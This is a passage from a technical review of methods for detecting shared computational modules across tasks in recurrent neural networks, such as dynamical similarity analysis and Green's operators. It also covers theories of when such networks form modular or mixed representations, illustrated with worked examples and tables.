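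The delays let a linear rule describe activity that it could not describe from the current value alone. Suppose a researcher sees only one coordinate of a steady rotation, $x_t = \cos(\omega t)$. The coordinate might rise or fall after a value of 0.5, so the current value does not determine the next one. Two successive values determine it through the linear rule $x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$. With enough delays, the same approach can approximate nonlinear dynamics.

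Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks of 50 units, each trained to store three bits. The networks differed in architecture, activation function (ReLU or tanh) and learning rate, but all used eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. A standard geometric comparison separated the networks by architecture and activation function, but the DSA distances between them were close to zero, and a classifier using those distances to predict a network's type performed near chance. In the reverse test, three kinds of network followed the same average paths but had different dynamics, with two stable points, a line of stable points or one stable point. DSA distinguished them by using the noise in individual trials, which shows how the state responds when pushed off the average path.

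Later work has turned the method on sharing between tasks, including *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024).

### Two networks that move an arm

In *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026) applied both kinds of score to two networks that control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. They compared five compound movements, each with an outward and a return part: a straight reach, a clockwise circle, a counter-clockwise circle, a figure-eight and an inverted figure-eight.

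The first network and the scoring protocol come from *Multitasking Recurrent Networks Utilize Compositional Strategies for Control of Movement* (Lazzari and Saxena, 2025). The network learned ten types of movement and has a rule input for each, just as the networks trained on the 15 cognitive tasks have one for each task. Lazzari and Saxena found that its activity occupied one low-dimensional region of state space across tasks, while different parts of a movement used perpendicular subspaces. Fixed points and DSA both indicated that movements with similar kinematics reused dynamics.

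The second network, CABRA, has a shared recurrent core and ten adapters, but no rule input. Each adapter adds its own learned correction to the core's state. A selector chooses one of five adapters for the outward part of a movement and one of the other five for the return.

| Average over pairs of tasks | Rule-input network | CABRA |
|---|---|---|
| Components kept | 12 | 25 |
| Subspace overlap | 0.69 | 0.18 |
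| Expected overlap of random subspaces | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| DSA distance | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The rule-input network used similar activity subspaces and dynamics for all five movements. CABRA kept the tasks in largely separate subspaces, and its DSA distances varied widely, from 0.05 to 0.44 among the pairs that Kumar and colleagues single out. They relate this variation to the direction the hand turns.

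However, a difference in turning direction alone cannot produce a nonzero DSA distance. If the network's state rotated clockwise in one task and counter-clockwise in another at the same speed, a reflection would turn one rotation into the other and the distance would be zero. The two circles have a distance of 0.44, so they must also differ in some other way, such as speed, decay or the effect of sensory feedback, unless the search failed to find the best alignment.

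CABRA also offers a rare check on DSA, because its selector shows exactly which adapters each task uses.

| Pair of tasks | DSA distance | Adapters in each task | Shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise circle and inverted figure-eight | 0.05 | 0 and 5; 4 and 7 | None |
| Counter-clockwise circle and reach | 0.11 | 3 and 7; 2 and 5 | None |
| Counter-clockwise circle and inverted figure-eight | 0.42 | 3 and 7; 4 and 7 | 7 |
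| Clockwise circle and counter-clockwise circle | 0.44 | 0 and 5; 3 and 7 | None |

DSA distance did not track shared adapters, the only kind of sharing known exactly here. The most similar pair has no adapter in common, while a pair that shares one of its three adapters is among the least similar. However, four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the adapters are only part of the network, since every task uses the same recurrent core. Swapping one return adapter for another also changed the movements only modestly.

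CABRA could also reuse its parts despite low overlap. Kumar and colleagues froze both networks and trained only a changing mixture of rule inputs or adapters to draw a new path with two petals. CABRA's error was about a seventh of the rule-input network's. They point out that targeted interventions would be needed to show which features of CABRA's organisation caused this advantage.

### Components, chance and shared inputs

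The overlaps of 0.69 and 0.18 come from different numbers of components, which could explain part of the gap. Suppose two tasks have the same first four components, which carry 80% of the variance, and all their other components are perpendicular. With 12 components per task, the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. With 25, it is 0.16, close to the value for CABRA, although the tasks still share 80% of their variance. Kumar and colleagues chose the number of components that captured 95% of the variance in each network, which is reasonable but includes many components that explain little variance. Plotting both the overlap and the variance explained against the number of components, m, would show whether two tasks differ in their main components or only in minor ones.

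The random baseline is also easy to exceed because its subspaces can point anywhere in a 256-dimensional space, whereas a trained network's activity usually stays within far fewer dimensions. If all the activity of the rule-input network lay within 20 dimensions, two random 12-dimensional subspaces within those dimensions would have an expected overlap of 0.6, and 0.69 would no longer look remarkable. A stricter baseline would use random subspaces drawn from the directions the network's activity occupies, or the overlaps between other pairs of tasks.

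Some overlap comes from the inputs and outputs that all tasks share. Suppose the stimulus and fixation inputs drive five of each task's 12 dimensions and the response uses another three. Two tasks with nothing else in common would then have an overlap of at least 8/12, or 0.67. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* gives an example from 20 networks that each learned five decision tasks. While the rule cue was on, four of the tasks occupied largely the same subspace, and their rule inputs also had highly correlated weights. Similar inputs could produce that overlap without any contribution from the recurrent connections. The fifth task, in which the options appeared one after another, had a subspace nearly perpendicular to that of the other four.

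Shared inputs and outputs do not guarantee high overlap, since all of CABRA's tasks use the same sensory inputs and muscle outputs, yet their overlap is low. To measure how much shared inputs and outputs contribute to the score in a given network, researchers could remove the input and output directions before computing it, or compute the same score in the untrained network.

The scores also depend on the stretch of time compared. Lazzari and Saxena's network used perpendicular subspaces for different parts of a movement, so comparing whole trials combines several subspaces for each task. Two tasks could then have a high overlap because the outward part of one resembles the return part of the other. For DSA, Kumar and colleagues used 90 delays on trials of 200 steps. If the return begins halfway, about four fifths of the delay windows include both parts, so the distance describes the whole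 movement. In the cognitive tasks, each change of input creates a new dynamical system, so fitting one matrix per task period would be more informative.

### Inputs that look like dynamics

DSA fits the observed activity without separating the network's own dynamics from the effects of outside input. Suppose a variable would halve at each step on its own, but an outside input adds back 0.4 of its current value. The variable then falls by only 10% per step, and the fit attributes this slow decay to the network. A network that controls an arm receives this kind of input, because its sensory feedback depends on the arm's movement, which depends on the network's state.

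In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) therefore fit two matrices, one for the effect of the previous state and one for the effect of the input, and compare them separately or together. They simulated four systems, one for each pairing of two recurrent matrices with two input matrices. In a sample run, they grouped the systems by true recurrent dynamics and measured how well each method separated the groups. The silhouette score was 0.60 for ordinary DSA and 0.94 for InputDSA. The method needs inputs that vary somewhat independently of the state. In the example with feedback of exactly 0.4, no analysis of the activity could divide the 0.9 into its two sources.

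### What a DSA distance can establish

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large distance settles whether two systems have the same dynamics. They define two systems as the same if they are conjugate, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling of states turns one into the other, so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step.

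DSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems because the relabelling that links them may stretch or bend the state space, which no rotation can undo. Godara and colleagues took a simple system that contracts towards a point and rewrote it in smoothly distorted coordinates. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the distortion grew. The distance from their own method, which considers only alignments that come from a relabelling, stayed at or below about 0.08, but the method had an advantage because they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one. Ostrow and colleagues had found that DSA was insensitive to smooth deformations of a ring attractor, so the effect of a deformation seems to depend on the system.

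Two systems can also have different dynamics even when the distance between them is small. *Beyond DSA* gives an example of two systems that shift endless sequences of symbols one place at a time, the first with two symbols and the second with three. Their exact, infinite-dimensional linear operators match perfectly after a generalised rotation. But 2ⁿ sequences repeat every n steps in the first system and 3ⁿ in the second, so no relabelling of the sequences can make the systems match. This is unlikely to happen in a trained network.

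*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network, instead of using the linear fit, to find a smooth change of coordinates that makes the directions of movement in two systems agree. By default, the method ignores speed, so it treats a fast rotation and a slow one as equivalent. That may be right for comparing mechanisms but wrong for tasks in which timing matters.

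The more serious limitation for identifying shared modules is that two tasks can match perfectly under DSA without sharing any part of the network. Suppose units 1 and 2 rotate the state in task A, and units 3 and 4 do so in task B. The connections within each pair are identical, and no connections link the two pairs. The DSA distance is then 0, even though the tasks share no unit, weight or direction. The network has learned the same mechanism twice, as the LSTM in the double-addition experiment apparently did.

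The alignment step causes this problem, but it is optional within one network. Two tasks in the same network have a common set of units, unlike two different networks, so researchers can also compare their matrices without alignment. If the matrices contain zeros for the directions a task never visits, the two separate pairs of units have an unaligned distance of 2 and an aligned distance of 0. A large unaligned distance with a small aligned one would suggest a duplicated mechanism, whereas two small distances would be better evidence of a shared one.

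DSA distances also lack a natural chance level, so it is hard to tell whether a distance of 0.12 is small. Splitting one task's trials in half and comparing the halves would provide a reference by showing how large a distance sampling error alone produces.

### Following a perturbation through the network

The scores so far start from the paths that activity takes when nothing disturbs it. Hazelden instead asks what would happen after a small push. At each moment of a trial, the Jacobian $J_t$ shows how a small change in the state affects the next state. Multiplying the Jacobians between times s and t gives the effect over a longer interval:

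$$P_{t,s} = J_{t-1}J_{t-2}\cdots J_s$$

The entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i at time t per unit of a small push to unit j at time s. The Green's operator contains these matrices for every pair of times. For a 256-unit network and a trial of 100 steps, it has about 655 million entries. Hazelden never builds it in full, because the effect of any chosen set of pushes can be calculated in one run through the trial.

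His pair of two-variable networks shows what the operator adds. Suppose again, for illustration, that each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.5, and that y feeds into x with a weight of 0.4 in the second network only. A unit push to y never affects x in the first network, but in the second it changes x by $0.9^k - 0.5^k$ after k steps, which peaks at 0.60 after three steps and then decays.

If y starts at zero, both networks follow the same path, so their subspace overlap is 1 and a DSA fit to this path finds no difference. If noise moves y enough for the fit to recover the full matrices, the DSA distance is 0.31 with these values. The networks are still conjugate, because x + y in the second is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, just as x is in the first, and replacing x with x + y turns one into the other. They therefore count as having the same dynamics if we ignore changes of variables,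 but not if we are studying how particular units influence each other, as in a lesion study.

### The similarity matrix for 15 tasks

Hazelden applied the method to a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks. He reduced each condition's operator to a smaller matrix G. For two conditions with matrices G and H, the similarity is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij} H_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2}}$$

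This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. The comparison does not include a rotation step, so if G keeps separate entries for separate units, the same mechanism in two groups of units would not automatically score as shared.

The similarity matrix had blocks that matched the computations already known from this family of networks. Hazelden measured the match by how well each score separated pairs that share a known computation from pairs that don't, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

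| Score, with eight trials per condition | AUC |
|---|---|
| Task variance | 0.941 |
| Green's operator | 0.920 |
| Covariance of activity | 0.852 |
| Strength of local amplification | 0.785 |

Task variance, a much simpler measure, did slightly better than the Green's operator. The comparison may favour task variance, because Driscoll and colleagues used it to identify the motifs that serve as the reference. Hazelden presents the Green's operator as a complement that adds information about mechanism.

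An AUC of 0.5, the score for guessing, is too low a baseline for these figures. Shuffling the labels while keeping each task period's type still gave the Green's operator an average AUC of 0.812. Most of its advantage over 0.5 therefore comes from distinguishing types of period, such as memory and response. The remaining advantage is still larger than chance would produce (p = 0.0002). The similarities were also stable, correlating at 0.959 between two separate sets of 16 trials.

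High similarities should also be interpreted with care because every unit in these networks keeps 80% of its activity from one step to the next in every task, which makes all short-term responses somewhat alike. Differences in similarity between pairs of tasks are therefore more informative than any single value. With the illustrative values for the two-variable pair, the one-step matrices have a similarity of 0.93 despite the missing connection, and the similarity takes five steps to fall to 0.73.

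For the category tasks, the apparent overlap depends on which summary is used. DMC and DNMC amplified perturbations by nearly the same amounts but in substantially different directions. Driscoll and colleagues had found that their network stores categories at the same two stable points in the corresponding tasks. These findings come from different networks, but both could hold in one, because two tasks can share a stable point and still differ in their response on the way to it. Hazelden also reports that the task-level pattern varies between models, with continuous memory and stimulus integration among its most stable parts. The score correlated with how well the tasks' training gradients agreed, but this relation was no longer distinct after he controlled for task variance, so he does not claim that the score uniquely predicts transfer or interference.

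Keeping the times and averaging over units instead shows when a perturbation matters. In the trained network, 35% of the response energy in MemoryPro was at long delays, compared with 2% in ReactPro, which requires no memory. Both figures were about 0.05% before training, so training had built a lasting pathway for the task that needs one. Because this measure averages over units, two tasks with similar timing profiles could still keep their memories in different places.

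### Amplification signatures

A related calculation replaces pushes to the activity with small changes to the network's weights and biases. The matrix $D_\theta h$ lists how each parameter θ would change the activity h at every moment. The Green's operator is one of its factors, because a changed weight first alters the activity locally and the network then carries that alteration forward. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* uses the product

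$$\mathrm{GeNTK} = (D_\theta h)(D_\theta h)^{\top}$$

whose size measures the overall sensitivity. GeNTK stands for "global empirical neural tangent kernel".

This sensitivity can rise sharply near a bifurcation. Suppose a weight change adds the same small amount to the activity at every step, and the network retains a fraction m of any deviation from one step to the next. The total effect approaches 1/(1 − m) times that amount, which is 10 times for m = 0.9 and 100 times for m = 0.99. When a fixed point is about to lose stability, m approaches 1 in one direction. Deviations in that direction come to outweigh all others, so the matrix is left with one effective dimension, or two if the network is about to start oscillating. The signature of a bifurcation is therefore a peak in the matrix's size together with a fall in its number of effective dimensions.

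In the 15-task network, the analysis held each task's rule and stimulus fixed and gradually moved the fixation input from its response value to its memory value. The bands of amplification along this range differed between tasks. The study compared these bands with traced fixed points only for MemoryPro.

The bands are a poor basis for claims about shared modules. They come from comparing two periods of the same task, so a band at the same input level in two tasks shows only that both tasks become sensitive at that level. One task might be forming a ring and the other a pair of points, in different subspaces. A peak also does not guarantee a bifurcation, since a change in a slow region of state space can produce a peak too. In their study, Hazelden and Shea-Brown do not infer motif reuse from the signatures alone.

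## Which modules does theory predict that tasks will share?

The methods described so far look for shared parts in a trained network. A theory would predict from the tasks which parts a network will share across them and, ideally, how large those parts will be. We could then check the measured clusters and subspaces against these predictions.

### A table of subtasks

The simplest theory is a table of the steps that each task needs. Driscoll and colleagues describe their tasks in this way, as combinations of subtasks such as memory, categorisation and delayed response. For four of the tasks, a table might look like this:

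| Task | Remember the direction | Reverse it | Respond after a go signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelayPro | | | Yes |
| MemoryPro | Yes | | Yes |
| DelayAnti | | Yes | Yes |
| MemoryAnti | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The predicted Jaccard index for two tasks is the number of subtasks they share divided by the number that at least one of them needs. DelayPro has an index of 1/2 with both MemoryPro and DelayAnti, and MemoryAnti has an index of 2/3 with each of those two tasks. The table therefore gives no reason to expect more sharing between tasks with the same response rule (pro or anti) than between tasks with the same timing (delay or memory).

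The prediction depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks. One could reasonably list "respond toward the stimulus" as a separate subtask. The index would then be 2/3 for both pairs with the same response rule, while for the pairs with the same timing it would fall to 1/3 (DelayPro and DelayAnti) and 1/2 (MemoryPro and MemoryAnti).

The table also doesn't show how many units each subtask uses. In its original form, it gives MemoryPro and MemoryAnti an index of 2/3. If memory used 40 units and the other two subtasks used 10 each, the tasks would share 50 of 60 units, or 83%. If reversal used the 40 instead, they would share only 20 of 60, or 33%.

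*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* formalizes the table by building six tasks from a shared pool of 10 epochs. It suggests using such a description as a baseline for the structure that emerges in trained networks.

Agreement between such a table and a network's clusters is weak evidence when the same table supplied the clusters' names. Driscoll and colleagues labeled each cluster by the task periods it served, using names such as "delayed response" or "anti stimulus". With so many clusters and a flexible list of subtasks, most clusters will fit some label, which makes the table hard to refute. Based on the table, for example, the response period of ReactAnti should resemble other anti computations, but it formed a cluster of its own. An analyst could count this against the table, or add "immediate reversal" as a new subtask and restore the agreement.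 The lesions provide better evidence, because a cluster's label doesn't determine which tasks will fail when that cluster is removed.

An analyst can also predict the result before testing the network, as Saha and colleagues did for Anti and DM 1. The original 20-task study had already classified this pair as disjoint based on the activity of softplus units, so the test by Saha and colleagues was more informative for tanh networks, where unit activity had not shown the separation.

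### The cheapest code for two variables

Another approach is to ask which representation would cost a network least. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, start from a set of variables that a network must represent, which they call sources. In their basic model, the activities **z** of the units depend linearly on the sources **s**, and a linear readout must recover the sources exactly:

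$$\mathbf{z} = W_{in}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_{in}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = W_{out}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{out}, \qquad \mathbf{z} \ge 0$$

Among all the representations that satisfy these conditions, the model selects the one that minimises

$$\big\langle \|\mathbf{z}\|^2 \big\rangle + \lambda\left(\|W_{in}\|^2 + \|W_{out}\|^2\right)$$

The first term is the average squared activity over the dataset, and the second is a penalty on the weights. The representation is modular if each unit depends on at most one source.

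Because activity cannot be negative, it matters which signals individual units follow. Suppose two sources vary independently between −1 and 1. A unit that follows one source needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, so two such units have a total squared bias of 2. If we rotate this code by 45°, the units follow $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each of these can fall to −√2, so each unit needs a bias of √2 and the total rises to 4. Without the constraint, neither code would need a bias and both would be equally efficient. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes this as breaking the rotational symmetry of the network.

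The theory fits the contrast between softplus and tanh networks, but not the small number of clusters in most ReTanh networks, whose activity is never negative either. It also assumes a penalty on activity, which the basic training objective for the 20 tasks did not include.

### A full square and a missing corner

The advantage of separate units depends on which combinations of values occur. Suppose a unit's activity is $s_1 + s_2 + b$, and compare it with two units whose activities are $s_1 + b'$ and $s_2 + b''$. If the sources are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, the only difference in squared activity comes from the biases. The mixed unit is cheaper when

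$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$$

With both sources between −1 and 1, the separate units each need a bias of 1, so the right side is 2. If both sources can be −1 at the same time, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, and its squared bias is 4. If the sum never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough. The squared bias is then 1.44, which is less than 2, so mixing is better.

Dorrell and colleagues extended this argument to any dataset. They subtract each source's mean, giving $\bar{s}_j$, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. They proved that the optimal representation is modular if and only if every way of mixing the sources, with weights $w_j$, satisfies

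$$\Big(\min_i \sum_j w_j \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k \langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_k \rangle > \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

Here i labels the data points. The first term on the left reflects the bias that a mixed unit needs, the second accounts for correlations between sources, and the right side reflects the biases of separate units. λ, the strength of the weight cost, does not appear.

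The following datasets illustrate the condition. Its two sides are given for a unit whose weights on both sources have magnitude 1 and the signs that most favour mixing.

| Dataset | Correlation | Left side | Right side | Optimal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Separate units |
| The same without the centre, (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | Separate units |
| The same nine without the corner (−1, −1) | −0.23 | 1.28 | 1.53 | Some mixed units |
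| 200 trials with values of ±1: 99 each of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), one each of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0.98 | 2.04 | 2 | Separate units |

Removing the corner changes the optimal code even though the two sources remain only weakly correlated. In the last dataset, the sources are almost identical but still get separate units, because all four corners occur. Deleting the single (1, −1) trial would make mixing optimal. The optimal code therefore depends on the sources' joint range, not their statistical independence.

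Geometrically, the same condition is that an ellipse determined by the dataset lies inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. The code is modular if and only if this holds. For the full set of nine points, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 inside a square. Without the corner point, the ellipse extends 0.95 from the centre towards the missing point, but the edge of the hull is only 0.88 away in that direction, so the code is not modular.

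Dorrell and colleagues confirmed these predictions numerically, including a switch from a modular to a mixed code after they removed one data point. A measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not predict which datasets would produce modular codes.

How much rare combinations matter depends on whether reconstruction must be exact. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors in exchange for a lower penalty, the model ignored very improbable points. Ordinary training also allows small errors, so a network trained that way might mix the sources in the last dataset.

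### Tests in recurrent networks

The first recurrent test used linear networks that had to produce two cosine waves. Suppose one frequency is twice the other, as with cos t and cos 2t. Whenever cos t is 1 or −1, cos 2t is 1, so the second wave is never at its minimum when the first is at either extreme. Two corners of the joint range are therefore missing, and the theory predicts units that mix the two waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, so the theory predicts separate units for each wave.

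The trained networks matched both predictions. They also used separate units when the ratio was a fraction such as 3/2, a case Dorrell and colleagues have proved only in limited settings. ReLU networks showed the same pattern in a harder version of the task that required converting two trains of pulses into waves at the sum and difference of the pulse frequencies.

In a second test, ReLU networks learned to reproduce the activity of randomly connected tanh networks. The researchers chose the tanh networks' inputs to control which combinations of activity occurred. Making the activities more strongly correlated did little to reduce modularity if the corners remained. Removing the corners led to mixing, and making them rarer led to mixing more gradually.

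The third test concerned an apparent conflict between recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. In one experiment, neurons that represented an animal's position continued to represent only position when rewards appeared, while in another their responses shifted towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues noted that every combination of position and reward could occur in the first experiment but not in the second. They trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, while in others it was in one of two fixed places. The networks used separate units for the two variables unless every room had fixed reward locations.

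A further simulation showed how an incomplete list of variables can make units look shared. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that units encoding the third responded to both known objects because of these correlations. Unit-by-unit comparisons between tasks could produce the same error if the analyst overlooked a variable that both tasks influence.

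### From variables to tasks

These tests show when two variables get separate units within a task. To apply the theory to MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, we first have to decide what the variables are.

We could treat the direction stored in each task as a separate variable. The network performs one task at a time, so one variable stays at its resting value while the other ranges from −1 to 1. If the resting value is 0, the joint range is a cross with all four corners missing. For a unit that weights both variables equally, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 2, so the theory predicts some mixed units. The same reasoning would predict mixed units for Anti and DM 1, but those tasks use largely separate units in softplus networks. The linear model leaves out those networks' rule inputs, which can switch units off.

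Alternatively, we could define a single variable, the direction of the upcoming response, that both tasks store. The tasks would then share a variable by definition, so there would be nothing left to predict from the theory. Either way, the analyst divides the tasks before making the prediction, as in the table of subtasks.

The two stimulus modalities would allow a clearer test, because they are separate variables that some tasks present together. The Ctx tasks include many combinations of stimulus strengths in the two modalities, which should favour separate units for each modality. Training a network without the Ctx and MultSen tasks would remove those combinations and should lead more units to respond to both modalities.

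Even with an agreed list of variables, the theory doesn't determine how many units represent each one. Suppose a unit has an activity of 2. We could replace it with two identical units with an activity of √2 each, by dividing the original unit's input weights, bias and output weights by √2. The total squared activity is still 4, the total squared weights are unchanged, and the readout receives the same signal. A variable could therefore occupy two units or two hundred with the same total squared activity and weights. The theory can predict whether tasks share units, but not what proportion they share.

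*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extended the theory to inputs that mix the sources linearly, and again gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. In this setting, the way the inputs represent two sources can lead a network to mix sources it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. A prediction therefore requires knowing both the range of the variables and how they enter the network.

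The same paper supports the practice of studying individual units. It shows that if the units' responses differ enough, any rotation that keeps all activity non-negative only reorders the units. In such a network, unit-level sharing reflects the optimal code rather than an arbitrary choice of axes. The result doesn't cover a network with silent spare units, because these would allow the copying described above.

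### What many judgements force a network to represent

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved what a system must represent if it performs enough tasks well. Their tasks are yes-or-no judgements about the same hidden D-dimensional stimulus **x**. The system receives noisy observations over time, possibly distorted by an unknown nonlinear function that keeps different inputs distinct. In task i, the system must decide whether $\mathbf{c}_i^\top \mathbf{x} > b_i$, so a flat boundary separates the "yes" stimuli from the "no" stimuli.

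Suppose that a system gives the correct probability of "yes" for every task, that there is noise, and that the boundaries point in at least D independent directions. The theorem says that its internal state must then contain the best estimate of all D stimulus variables:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}(t) = (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top \left( \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\, \Phi^{-1}\big(\hat{\mathbf{Y}}(t)\big) + \mathbf{b} \right)$$

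Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the estimate, the rows of C are the vectors $\mathbf{c}_i$, σ is the noise level, t is the number of observations, $\hat{\mathbf{Y}}$ lists the probabilities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The reason is that each probability reveals how far the system's estimate is from a boundary. Suppose that $\sigma/\sqrt{t} = 0.1$ and the system gives a probability of 0.84 that $x_1 > 0$. Because Φ(1) = 0.84, its estimate of $x_1$ must be one standard error above the boundary, at 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.5 that $x_2 > 0.2$, its estimate of $x_2$ must be 0.2. The two answers determine the estimated point (0.1, 0.2). Without noise, the answers would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of each boundary the stimulus was on.

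If the output function is S-shaped, a linear readout can approximately recover the estimate from the network's state. With random boundaries and many more tasks than dimensions, the variables also lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues found the predicted representations in recurrent networks, including a two-dimensional continuous attractor for stimuli with two variables. Their transformers, which are feedforward, needed fewer tasks to develop perpendicular representations.

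The theorem is about which variables a network represents, but it also implies that a network doesn't need a separate representation for each task. For example, 20 judgements about a two-dimensional stimulus can all use the same two-dimensional estimate. A network could still keep two copies of the estimate and use each for ten of the judgements. It would satisfy the theorem, as would a network with one copy, but the overlap between tasks would be very different in the two networks. The theorem doesn't predict clusters either, because the perpendicular directions need not line up with units.

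### Why training reuses attractors

A theory of optimal representations does not explain which of several good solutions training will find. In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, Turner and Barak (2023) studied how the solution develops. They trained tanh networks on simple tasks that each required one kind of dynamics, such as a pair of stable fixed points, a limit cycle or a line of fixed points. Each task had its own input and output channels, so no sharing could come from a common stimulus or response. The inputs and outputs also had the same statistics in every task, and there was no rule input.

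The result depended on what the network had to do with the other task's output.

| Training | Requirement | Typical result for two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Only one task is active, and training ignores the other output | Both tasks use the same attractor, or neighbouring parts of one |
| Orthogonal | Only one task is active, and the other output must be zero | Separate attractors |
| Parallel | Both tasks occur in the same trial | As many attractor states as the combined memories require |

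For each pair of tasks, Turner and Barak trained 30 networks with gated training and 30 with orthogonal training. In nearly all the gated networks, a linear classifier could not separate the activity of the two tasks. This was true even for some pairs that seem to need different dynamics, such as fixed points and limit cycles.

A single unit shows why the requirements matter. If its next activity is tanh(1.5h), where h is its current activity, it has stable fixed points at about 0.86 and −0.86 and can store one bit. If only one task is active at a time, both tasks can use this unit, because the network never stores two bits at once. In parallel training, the network must store four combinations of two bits, so two stable states are not enough. In orthogonal training, the output for task B must be zero whichever bit task A has stored. A linear readout cannot give zero at both fixed points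 and also distinguish between them when task B is active, so the tasks need different states.

Turner and Barak call the tendency to share a simplicity bias and explain it by the order in which attractors form. At first, only the state at zero is stable, and activity from every task decays to it. As training strengthens the recurrent weights, this state becomes unstable and a pair of stable fixed points appears. Inputs from both tasks now lead to these points. If they are good enough for both tasks, the error falls and there is little pressure to form another attractor. Snapshots of networks during training supported this account, since drops in error coincided with new unstable directions at zero. For sets of two to six tasks that each stored one bit, gated networks needed only one unstable direction, but orthogonal and parallel training produced more as the number of tasks grew.

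Training in the gated setting favors shared attractors but does not require them. When Turner and Barak continued training networks with separate attractors in the gated setting, with added noise, the attractors stayed separate.

Like the gated networks, the 15-task networks perform one task at a time, so the simplicity bias could explain why Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs even in large, noise-free networks, which had plenty of units. But the 15-task networks also receive a rule input throughout the trial, which can give each task its own dynamics, and all their tasks use the same outputs. The explanation is plausible, but Turner and Barak did not test it under these conditions.

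### How much of an attractor do two tasks share?

Turner and Barak also came close to predicting an amount of overlap. They trained networks on tasks that each required remembering the latest input $v$ and reporting one of six functions of it: $v$, $v^2$, $v^4$, $1-v$, $(1-v)^2$ or $(1-v)^4$. In the networks they display, all six tasks used the same line of fixed points but could occupy different stretches of it. They measured the distance between two tasks' representations as 1 minus the Jaccard index of the positions the tasks use along the line, and compared it with two measures of how different the functions are. The first is the squared difference between the functions' values, averaged over all inputs. The second is the squared difference between their steepness (the absolute value of the slope).

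| Pair of functions | Squared difference in value | Squared difference in steepness |
|---|---|---|
| v and 1 − v | 0.33 | 0 |
| v and v² | 0.03 | 0.33 |

If overlap depends on similarity in values, v and v² should overlap more than v and 1 − v, but if it depends on similarity in steepness, they should overlap less. Across the trained networks, steepness predicted overlap much better than values did. Its relation to overlap was even stronger in networks that learned only two tasks.

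Steepness matters because the path from input to attractor is nonlinear, while the path from attractor to output is linear. The network can turn v into 1 − v by reversing the sign of the readout and adding a constant, so it can store the same states for both tasks. To compute v², it needs states with different spacing, because a linear readout cannot turn v into v².

This theory concerns tasks as well as variables, and it predicts graded overlap from the tasks' definitions. Pairs of tasks with more similar steepness should overlap more, but the theory doesn't predict exactly how much. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers distinguish positions along the line, and it measures shared states rather than shared mechanisms. Two tasks could occupy opposite halves of the line and have a Jaccard index of 0, even though the same recurrent weights maintain both halves.

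### Solutions that training does not usually find

If simplicity comes from training and not from the tasks, other solutions should exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a way to find them. The researchers first train a reference network, then train a second network on the same task with the objective

$$L' = L + \lambda S$$

where L is the usual error and S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the second network's activity. Before calculating S, they remove the part of each network's activity that drives the output, since this part has to be similar if both perform the task. They can then train a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

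The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference network. If the new network kept the old solution and added a large amount of irrelevant activity, it would still be penalized, because the reference could be predicted from the old solution. If the penalty instead measured how well the reference predicts the new network, the irrelevant activity would lower it without any change in the mechanism.

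On a context-dependent task, all the networks trained in the standard way found essentially the same solution, across 10 random seeds for each of four initial weight scales. The penalised networks used oscillating activity instead, and sometimes performed better than the standard networks in conditions outside the training range. Agreement across many standard networks therefore shows that training tends to produce a particular solution, but does not show that the task requires it.

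The study looked for alternative solutions to single tasks, so it makes no prediction about overlap. Applying the same penalty to a multi-task network could show whether the network can perform MemoryPro and MemoryAnti as well without the shared ring as with it.

### How one task's errors change another task's activity

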